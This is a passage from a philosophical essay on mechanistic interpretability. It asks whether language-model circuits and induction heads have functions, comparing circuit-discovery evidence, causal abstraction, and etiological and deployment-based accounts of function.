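Rai and colleagues built such datasets. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, half the examples were sums such as "10 + 50 =". The other half were questions about what a box contained, given a list of which object was in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C. The circuit found for sums alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on sums but −0.17 on the box questions. The circuit found for the box questions alone scored 0.60 on those but only 0.12 on sums, so the two tasks seem to depend on different mechanisms. Yet the program returned a single circuit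 for the mixture, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on the box questions.

In the mixed circuit, 28 per cent of the connections also belonged to both separate circuits, 15 per cent only to the one for sums, 55 per cent only to the one for boxes, and 2 per cent to neither. The program had apparently combined two mechanisms, and this could not be seen from the faithfulness scores. If a circuit's function were the task used to find it, the mixed circuit's function would be to add numbers and find things in boxes.

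A circuit may also score well without working as it does inside the whole network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that overwriting everything else gives the remaining parts unusual inputs, and a circuit can score well because it copes with those inputs. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and tested how often each gave the same answer as the whole network on new prompts. Across four discovery methods, the circuit that agreed less often did better on the usual score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. They then took 100 persistent cases like this and restored some of the signals that the circuits would receive in the intact network, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them.

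Their own standard is also imperfect, because to find out how a circuit answers new prompts, they still had to overwrite the rest of the network, this time with activity from other prompts. But they got the same kind of reversal with circuits they made themselves by swapping components in and out of known ones, so the comparison doesn't depend on a search program having failed.

Searching through many candidates makes the problem worse, because the best score among a thousand circuits will be partly due to luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when researchers scan many circuits and refine their hypotheses as they go. Geng and colleagues addressed this kind of luck by using separate prompts for finding, scoring and testing circuits. But if all the prompts come from the same templates, separating them doesn't show whether the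 circuit has the same role outside those templates.

### Many explanations of one behaviour

We may not know what a circuit's parts do even if the circuit reproduces a task perfectly. For example, a network that computes XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One of its neurons might compute 2A + B and another A + 2B, with later layers computing the answer from these two neurons.

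| A | B | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If we count the first neuron as "on" above 0.5, it detects whether A or B is 1. If we count the second as "on" above 2.5, it detects whether A and B are both 1. The output is then 1 when the first is on and the second is off. But we could also swap the two thresholds, so the first neuron detects "and" and the second detects "or". Or we could set both thresholds at 1.5, so the first neuron stores A and the second stores B. All three readings fit every row of the table.

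Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives systematically. They trained a small network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for a program to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that performed the task perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total, in which every neuron's activity consistently matched a logic gate.

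They repeated the search on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons, trained on various logic gates. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone.

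These are toy networks, and nobody can count all the circuits in a language model. But researchers can extract several circuits for the same task and compare them. Makou and colleagues did this for copying, the task that best suits induction heads. The models had to continue sequences such as A B C D … A B C with D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits looked different, but they worked about equally well on tokens of every frequency. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

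The researchers compare the remaining connections to spandrels, Gould and Lewontin's term for features of organisms that arise as by-products rather than adaptations. The comparison is useful but slightly misleading, because a spandrel is a by-product of how the organism developed, whereas these connections ended up in a particular circuit as a by-product of how a program searched. That leaves open what, if anything, they are for in the network.

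Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that such circuits are generally interchangeable. He used the sentences about Mary and John again to run circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work. Fewer than half produced an acceptable circuit. Among the 7,561 that did, the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated. He also had a program write a short statement, based on each circuit, of where the behaviour came from. About 48 per cent of these statements attributed it mainly to early layers and 44 per cent to late ones.

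The two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues varied the input while using the same method, whereas Mahale varied the method. Copying may also have a clearer mechanism than choosing between two names. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for continuing repeated sequences carried over between all the versions of the task they tried. Mahale studied only one task in one small model, and circuits of the same size agreed more with each other than random ones would. Even so, someone who runs the program once on a task like his has little reason to trust what it suggests about which parts of the network perform the task.

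Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that finding *a* circuit which produces a behaviour doesn't show that it is *the* circuit. Having several circuits doesn't always threaten a function claim, though, because "this head is for copying" doesn't imply that no other head copies. The three readings of the XOR neurons are a more serious problem because they ascribe different roles to the same neuron, and at most one can be right if the neuron has a single role.

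### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also hide what a part does. Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, expecting the network to fail, but the difference between the two scores fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads had taken over much of the Name Movers' role, and the researchers called them Backup Name Movers. Four of these had behaved much like Name Movers before the removal. The rest had been doing other things, and one had been copying "John".

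In the undisturbed network, the Name Movers contribute more to the right answer than other heads do, although the 5 per cent drop alone might suggest that they hardly matter. Ablation can therefore miss most of a contribution. In the two-weight example, it detected the contribution but did not show that training was removing it.

To measure the compensation, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, calculate a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token. They replace that output with one from an unrelated text and see how far the score falls. If the direct effect was 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3, which they call self-repair. In Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete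 and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the score rose when they replaced a helpful head's output.

Some of the repair does not depend on the backup heads, so repair alone does not show that they are *for* backing up the Name Movers. Before the output, the network divides its running total by a number that reflects the total's size. Suppose one head contributes 1 to a score of 5, and removing it shrinks the divisor by 5 per cent. The remaining 4 then becomes about 4.2, so the score falls by only about 0.8. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for perhaps 30 per cent of the repair of direct effects.

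GPT-2 small also has two heads that normally lower the score of names that other heads have copied. When the Name Movers are removed, these two heads have less to lower. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task to them. They compensate by doing less of what they usually do, so this compensation is a poor reason to call them backups.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the real backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. If so, these heads would have lowered the loss during training by taking over when others were off. An account based on training history would then give them the function of backing up. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

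Nobody switched parts off while training those models, so a head can't have gained its weights by standing in for a missing part. It might still have gained them by helping when other heads happened to do badly on ordinary text. Or compensation might be a side effect, as it would be under a speculative hypothesis that Rushing and Nanda discuss, in which each layer refines the prediction left by earlier ones. Ablating the finished network gives the same result in either case.

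Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty. Hu and colleagues mention a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing it disrupts singing at once, but birds that lose it permanently soon recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so the disruption doesn't show that the silenced region itself produces the song. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since an ablation may show that a part makes a difference without showing which operation it performs.

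### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is an attempt to specify the role as well. It starts with a proposed algorithm and a match, which pairs a variable *X* in the algorithm with some components *V* in the network. The match includes a rule, τ, for reading a value of *X* from the activity of *V*. We then run the network on one input, *b*, but overwrite *V* with the activity it has on another input, *s*. We make the corresponding change to the algorithm, by running it on *b* but giving *X* the value that τ reads from that activity. If N is the network's output and A is the algorithm's, the network implements the algorithm under this match only if, for every variable with a match and all inputs *b* and *s*,

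N(*b*; *V* ← *V*(*s*)) = A(*b*; *X* ← τ(*V*(*s*)))

This can distinguish the three readings of the XOR neurons. Suppose the later layers output 1 when the first neuron is above 0.5 and the second is not above 2.5. We run the network on the input 0, 0, but set the first neuron to 1, the value it has when A is 0 and B is 1. The network now outputs 1. If the first neuron detects "or", the algorithm also outputs 1, because we have switched "or" on and left "and" off. If the neuron detects "and" or stores A, our change leaves that variable at 0, so the algorithm still outputs 0. Only the "or" reading matches the network's output, so this one intervention rules out the other two, even though they fitted every ordinary input.

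One could test the induction circuit similarly. The proposed algorithm records at each position which token came before, then finds a record that matches the current token. Suppose a researcher replaces the previous-token head's output at B with its output when B follows another token, X. If the algorithm is right, a second A should no longer make the induction head attend to B, but a later X should. This test is more informative than showing that predictions get worse without the previous-token head, because they could get worse for many reasons.

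But such tests don't always leave a single answer. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms against their XOR network and found 159 matches that passed every intervention, including some for each algorithm. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks in their wider experiments had exactly one successful match.

The rule τ can also make the test too easy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rule can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Intuitively, this is because a complicated enough rule can carry out the algorithm itself. If *V* stores only the two inputs, for example, a rule that computes XOR could produce the answer from *V* before the network has computed it. Most researchers therefore allow only linear rules, which read a variable from a weighted sum of activities.

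This restriction doesn't have to depend on what interests the researcher. An attention head reads vectors through tables of weights, which is a linear operation, so a linear rule picks out only information that a later head could read directly. But this only partly justifies the restriction, because neurons also apply a nonlinear step. Sutter and colleagues argue that without the linear restriction there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a more accurate match.

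A researcher's interests affect which algorithm they test and how detailed they make it, much as Cummins's functions are relative to an analysis. Someone studying predictions might treat the whole induction head as one step, while someone studying attention would separate the matching from the copying. But once the researcher has specified the algorithm and how it corresponds to the network, the result of the intervention doesn't depend on what they wanted to find.

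Joshi and colleagues describe another kind of relativity, which is easy to confuse with this one. A magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. What researchers can discover about a network likewise depends on which interventions they can make. But the magnetised filing was magnetised before anyone tested it, so a limit on our tools gives us no reason to think that the roles of a network's parts depend on our interests.

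Like Cummins's definition, a successful match doesn't distinguish correct predictions from errors, because the induction circuit implements the same algorithm in both cases. We can use causal abstraction to describe precisely what the heads do, but we need something else, such as their training history, to say that they are *for* correct predictions.

### Tests that the selection rule cannot guarantee

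A claim about a part's role is more credible if it leads to a prediction that could have failed. Wang and colleagues thought that the network finds the right name by detecting which name occurs twice, so they wrote passages in which *both* names occurred twice, for example by putting "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The network ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

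This is good evidence that the network relies on repeated names, but weaker evidence about the particular heads, because the test measures only the whole network's behaviour. The researchers also admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. In a stronger test, they would predict which heads change their behaviour, and how, before looking.

Testing a circuit on new versions of a task can show that a claim about its function is too broad. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, with changes such as using three people instead of two. The circuit for each variant remained faithful on the other in only 43 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for naming the first object in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. It would be misleading to say that this circuit is for remembering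 which box contains what, but the researchers might well have said so if they had tested only the first object.

Researchers can also identify the parts before they run the search. Makou and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task with two cues. One cue signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and the other that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. They ablated components directly and confirmed that, in six models, the two rules relied on different groups of components. They then ran their circuit-discovery program, which detected the difference. This makes it more credible that the program would have detected separate mechanisms for common and rare tokens in the copying task if there had been any.

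*MechRL* (2026) suggests comparing a new circuit with already identified components, and checking that the behaviour collapses without the circuit and that a random circuit of the same size doesn't work. The last two checks show that these particular parts matter, but not what each one does. The comparison with earlier work is more informative, unless the earlier researchers chose their components by the same rule on the same kind of data. In that case, agreement shows only that two searches for the same thing had the same result.

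When two accounts of a part's role are both plausible, the most useful intervention is one where they predict different results. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice, whose brains are active on both sides while they prepare to move. Each side might work alone, the two might be duplicates, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the animal had to move. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other.

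Wang and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on induction heads. Two heads in their circuit pass the usual tests on repeated random tokens. But in the sentences about Mary and John, copying what followed the first "John" would only produce "went". The heads might instead be passing on the name "John" or the position where it first occurred. Either would help later heads avoid that name.

To find out, the researchers replaced the output of these heads, and of others that detect repeated tokens, with output from altered sentences. When they changed the information about position, the drop in the score difference was at least 88 per cent as large as when they interfered with the later heads directly. When they changed the names but kept the positions the same, the effect was less than 8 per cent as large. In these sentences, then, the heads' output mainly points to a position, though the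 researchers did not work out how the heads produce it.

Nobody designed the tests on random tokens with this task in mind, so it was a real discovery that the same heads copy in one kind of text and point in another. The claim that "induction heads are for copying" may therefore be incomplete. On an account based on training history, pointing is also one of their functions if it helped shape their weights. Ablating heads in the finished network cannot show whether it did.

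## Functions that come from designers and users

Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia wants the right answer and doesn't care what shaped the chatbot's weights. The company that runs the chatbot wants to provide that answer. Wants like these seem to determine what most manufactured things are for. A knife is for cutting because people make and use knives to cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard definition of an artefact as an object that someone intentionally makes to accomplish some purpose, and a language model clearly fits it.

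Preston, in *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype*, notes that philosophical theories of biological function must do without any agent's intentions, whereas people commonly assume that an artefact has no function without them. People disagree about whose intentions count and whether intentions are enough. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists accounts that start from designers' intentions, users' goals and practices, a part's causal role in a larger system (such as a spam filter in an email program), or a history of selection and use.

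An induction head is an awkward case for the accounts that rely on intentions, because the engineers who deliberately made the network didn't intend to make the head.

### Whether engineers must know what the parts do

Hurshman argued in 2024 that such parts have no functions of this kind. As a 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, reports the argument, the components of opaque neural networks lack functions derived from intentions because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. In steps, the argument might run:

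1. A component has a function derived from someone's intentions only if that person has certain beliefs about how it works.
2. Engineers have no such beliefs about the components of an opaque network.
3. So these components have no functions derived from the engineers' intentions.

Premise 2 is true of most language models when engineers train them, but not of the network in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, because the researchers wrote down the attention pattern they wanted before training. It also stops being true once researchers work out what a component does. Engineers who have read Olsson and colleagues can have true beliefs about the induction heads in their own models, but it would be odd if those heads acquired a function when the engineers read the paper.

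Kroes, in *Theories of Technical Functions*, distinguishes ascribing a function from assigning one, which explains why this seems odd. Someone who *ascribes* a function expresses a belief about what something is for, which can be false, while someone who *assigns* a function gives the thing that function. A researcher who reads a head's weights and concludes that it is for copying ascribes a function to the head, as Harvey did to the heart. A company that releases a model as a question-answering service assigns a function to the model. The argument therefore depends on whether assigning a function to the whole model can also give functions to parts that nobody knows about.

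The abstract's author thinks it can, and defines "deployment functions" in two steps. With "if" strengthened to "if and only if", they are:

- A system *S* has the deployment function of *G*-ing if and only if agents design, deploy or use *S* to *G*.
- A component *x* of *S* has the deployment function of *F*-ing if and only if *S* has the deployment function of *G*-ing and *x* contributes to this by *F*-ing.

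The second step has the form of Boorse's definition, except that the goal belongs to people outside the system. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) similarly treats deep networks as mechanisms defined by their purposes and breaks them into components to see what each contributes.

The author's main example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but the author holds that the minerals had the function of forming them because this helped the concrete survive in the sea, as the Romans wanted. The minerals formed through reactions between water and rock without a builder putting them there, much as language models have induction heads that no engineer put there.

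This is a good reason to doubt premise 1, since people have long relied on materials without knowing how they work. It isn't a proof, because Hurshman could reply that the minerals merely explain why the concrete lasted, and that calling this their function adds nothing. The author needs to show that the label adds a standard the minerals could fail to meet. A Roman builder might well have called a batch that crumbled in the sea defective, but if it crumbled because the minerals never formed, it contained no minerals that could have malfunctioned.

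### Three requirements

According to the abstract, an account of function meant to explain what an AI system's internal states represent should set a norm, allow for misrepresentation, and be relevant to what interpretability researchers want to explain. The author grants that etiological accounts meet the first two requirements and argues that only deployment functions meet all three.

The norm for a component comes from the whole system. If people run a chatbot to answer questions, it is supposed to answer them, just as a cook's knife is supposed to cut. The author infers that a component malfunctions if it fails to make its characteristic contribution to the system, whereas on Cummins's definition it would merely play a different causal role.

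The second step of the definition doesn't support this inference. A damaged head that can no longer copy contributes nothing by copying, so copying is no longer its deployment function. The definition therefore rules out malfunction just as Cummins's does.

We could repair the definition by taking the head's "characteristic" contribution to be what it contributed before the damage, or what the same head contributes in undamaged copies of the model. Either reading would give the damaged head a function without mentioning training. But the function would then depend on the head's past or on its relation to other copies, and no longer only on what the head contributes now.

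On the standard theories that the abstract describes, a state represents whatever condition in the world it has the function of carrying information about, so deployment functions affect what a network's features represent. In Williams's example, a model trained only to predict text still succeeds if it answers "Warsaw" after Poland has moved its capital. But if people use the model to find out about Poland, the features that usually help by carrying information about its capital have the function of doing so, and they fail when the model answers "Warsaw".

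Such a failure isn't always misrepresentation. A thermometer with a blank display carries no information about the temperature, but it doesn't show a wrong temperature. To explain misrepresentation, the author also needs to say what the rest of the network does with the feature, such as raising the score of "Warsaw" because of it.

Etiological functions are said to fail the third requirement. Researchers ascribe representations to parts of a model so they can predict its failures, correct faulty behaviour and build models that serve people better. The author concludes that researchers want to know what the parts contribute to the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from the roles the parts had in training.

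This is a fairly good description of an engineer repairing a chatbot, but not of a researcher who wants to know why induction heads form. Even the engineer may need to know the chatbot's training history. If the chatbot repeats its users' mistakes, it helps to know that repeating earlier text lowered the loss in training, because this suggests which other questions the chatbot will get wrong.

### A head that helps prediction and harms answers

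A hypothetical case shows where the two accounts disagree. A company trains a model only to predict text, then deploys it to answer questions. A user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and later asks what the capital is. When the model completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is", an induction head attends to the earlier "Sydney" and raises that word's score.

In the training text, a passage that has called Sydney the capital once will usually do so again. Suppose that at this point in such passages, the next token is "Sydney" 80 per cent of the time and "Canberra" 20 per cent of the time. The average loss is then

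*L* = −0.8 ln *p*(Sydney) − 0.2 ln *p*(Canberra)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each city. With invented but plausible probabilities, the head has these effects:

| | *p*(Sydney) | *p*(Canberra) | Average loss in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the head | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Without the head | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.36 |

The head more than halves the loss on these passages, but it also reduces the probability of the right answer from 0.7 to 0.3. Suppose it does similar harm on most questions people ask, and so makes the chatbot worse overall.

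On the etiological account, the head is for copying, since training gave it its weights partly because copying lowered the loss. On the deployment account, the head has no function in the chatbot, because its copying doesn't contribute to answering questions. For comparison, suppose another head helps the model recall "Canberra", which lowered the loss in training and now improves the answers.

| What happens | Etiological account | Deployment account |
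|---|---|---|
| The induction head copies "Sydney" and the answer is wrong | the head does what it is for | the chatbot fails, but the head has no function to fail at |
| Someone disables the induction head and the answers improve | the head malfunctions | no malfunction |
| Someone disables the recall head and the answers get worse | the head malfunctions | the head malfunctions, if its earlier contribution counts |

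The induction head does not malfunction on either account when it copies the wrong city, although an engineer would probably call it the faulty part. The engineer might mean only that it is the wrong part for this job, just as a winter tyre in perfect condition can be a bad tyre for a summer race.

The second row is a bigger problem for the etiological account, which implies that improving the chatbot left one of its heads malfunctioning. That sounds strange only if "malfunctioning" means "in need of repair". Neutering a cat also stops some of its organs from doing what they are for, but the owner doesn't want them repaired. The two accounts contradict each other only if each is meant to cover every kind of function. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that people impose ends on AI systems through design, training and deployment, and that the ends they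 impose at different levels can conflict. If so, someone who calls a head broken should say which end it fails to serve.

The conflict would probably shrink if the company trained the model further on answers that people prefer. Copying "Sydney" would then raise the new loss, and training would tend to weaken the copying. An etiological account that counts only recent training would then also imply that copying is not what the head is for.

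The company's choices could also count as selection. If it tries ten models and keeps the one that answers questions best, that model is there because it answers questions. *Rethinking Functions* (2024) describes a dispute over such cases. Hundertmark and colleagues argue that selection can account for the functions of artefacts, and their opponents reply that contribution to a goal accounts better for the functions of new artefacts. The opponents have a point about chatbots, because a company that builds only one model and releases it to answer questions has given it that function before anyone asks it anything.

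### Opposite uses, and no use

Suppose one person uses the chatbot to check facts, and another uses it to invent believable wrong answers for a quiz. The model then has two deployment functions. A head that lowers the scores of false statements contributes to checking facts but hinders writing the quiz. If the head stops working, the fact-checker can call this a malfunction, but the quiz writer gets better results.

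*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2025) describes a similar case, an electronic gate that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high voltages stand for 1 and low ones for 0, and "or" if the convention is reversed. Two engineers who use opposite conventions don't disagree about what the gate does with voltages. Likewise, the fact-checker and the quiz writer can agree about everything the head does. But "this head is malfunctioning" is incomplete until someone says which use they mean, much as Cummins's functions are incomplete without an analysis.

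If one company builds a model as a text predictor and another turns it into a chatbot, it seems better to accept both functions than to give priority to the one its makers intended. Two assignments of function can both be in force, as when a couple use the same room as an office and a nursery, even though two contradictory ascriptions can't both be true. Koslicki, in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes views on which an artefact is what its original author intended it to be. Applied to functions, such a view might imply that the chatbot is still for predicting text. The deployment account would then lose much of its relevance to how people use models now.

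A more serious problem is that the first step counts *any* use. Someone might run a language model on a home computer in winter just to warm the room. Heating would then be the system's deployment function, and the induction head would have the function of giving off heat, which has so far been the standard example of a side effect. Fourie points out that physical systems give off heat whatever ends people impose on them, but on this definition any useful contribution to an imposed end is a function. The author could count only regular uses, or only those that designers had in mind. But a regular use can be eccentric, and if only the designers' plans counted, users couldn't give a model a new function.

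The opposite problem arises when nobody uses the model. A knife in a drawer is still for cutting, and because the definition includes the word "design", a chatbot that a company built but never released can also have a function. If a company turns a text predictor into a chatbot and later abandons it, the model's parts keep their functions in the chatbot only if past deployment counts. If only current use counted, these parts could lose their functions whenever the last user logged off and regain them when someone logged back on. Past intentions should therefore count, which makes the account partly historical. This is consistent with the abstract's claim, which is only that deployment functions don't depend on how the system was *trained*.

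A fault in a storage device could happen to produce a perfect copy of the chatbot's weights. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, argues that something is an artefact of a certain kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make one, so the copy would not be the same kind of artefact as the chatbot. Its heads would still acquire functions on the deployment account as soon as someone used the copy to answer questions, but on the training-history account they would have none, however many people came to rely on them.

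### Whether intentions lead back to functions

The second step of the definition uses the word "function", but we can remove it by substituting the first step:

A component *x* of *S* has the deployment function of *F*-ing if and only if agents design, deploy or use *S* to *G*, and *x* contributes to *S*'s *G*-ing by *F*-ing.

The definition is therefore not circular in its wording. It also avoids the regress that Cummins identified, because *S* doesn't get its function from a larger system. It does appeal to a goal, since people who use a system *to* do something have a goal, but neither the head nor the network needs to have one.

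A larger circle may lie in the intentions themselves. Intentions are about things, including things that don't exist yet, such as a harbour that a Roman builder is still planning. The harbour can't have caused the builder's plan, so we cannot explain what the plan is about by saying that the harbour caused it. In their dialogue, Ramana and colleagues discuss a similar case, that of Santa Claus, whom a brain can represent although he has never had any effect on it. Teleosemantics instead explains what a state represents by its function. If this explanation also covers intentions, it seems to lead back to where we started:

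1. What a component is for depends on what people intend.
2. What people intend depends on what states of their brains represent.
3. What those states represent depends on what they are for.

Bigelow and Pargetter raised this worry about the nutcracker, and the same answer works here. The circle would be vicious only if all functions came from intentions, and the functions in step 3 don't. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* describes the function that teleosemantics appeals to as an effect that an evolutionary process has selected.

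Millikan argues that a mechanism with a general function can give new functions to the particular states it produces. This offers a reply to the objection that evolution cannot have selected brain states for representing chatbots, since our ancestors had none. The mechanism that changes a cuttlefish's skin, for example, is for matching whatever the animal is lying on. If the animal settles on a tank floor unlike anything its ancestors encountered, its new pattern is for matching *that* floor. Similarly, the mechanisms with which people make plans may have evolved to guide behaviour towards whatever a plan describes, even if the plan is for something new.

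This solution has the odd consequence that if a duplicate of an engineer formed by chance in a swamp, her brain states would represent nothing, at least at first, and she would have no intentions, because she would have no evolutionary history. A network that only she had built and used would have no deployment function, and neither would its heads. Someone who finds this absurd can reject teleosemantics, which also removes the circle, but they will need another explanation of how intentions can be about anything.

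The definition also refers to "agents", which could include AI systems. Suppose an AI agent trains a small network for some task, and no person has decided what the network is for. If the agent's states represent things only because of their deployment functions, as the abstract's author proposes for AI systems, then the content of its plan for the network depends on what people use the agent for. The explanation still ends with people and their evolutionary history. But if two AI agents used only each other, and no person had ever designed, deployed or used either for anything, neither could have a deployment function until the other did.
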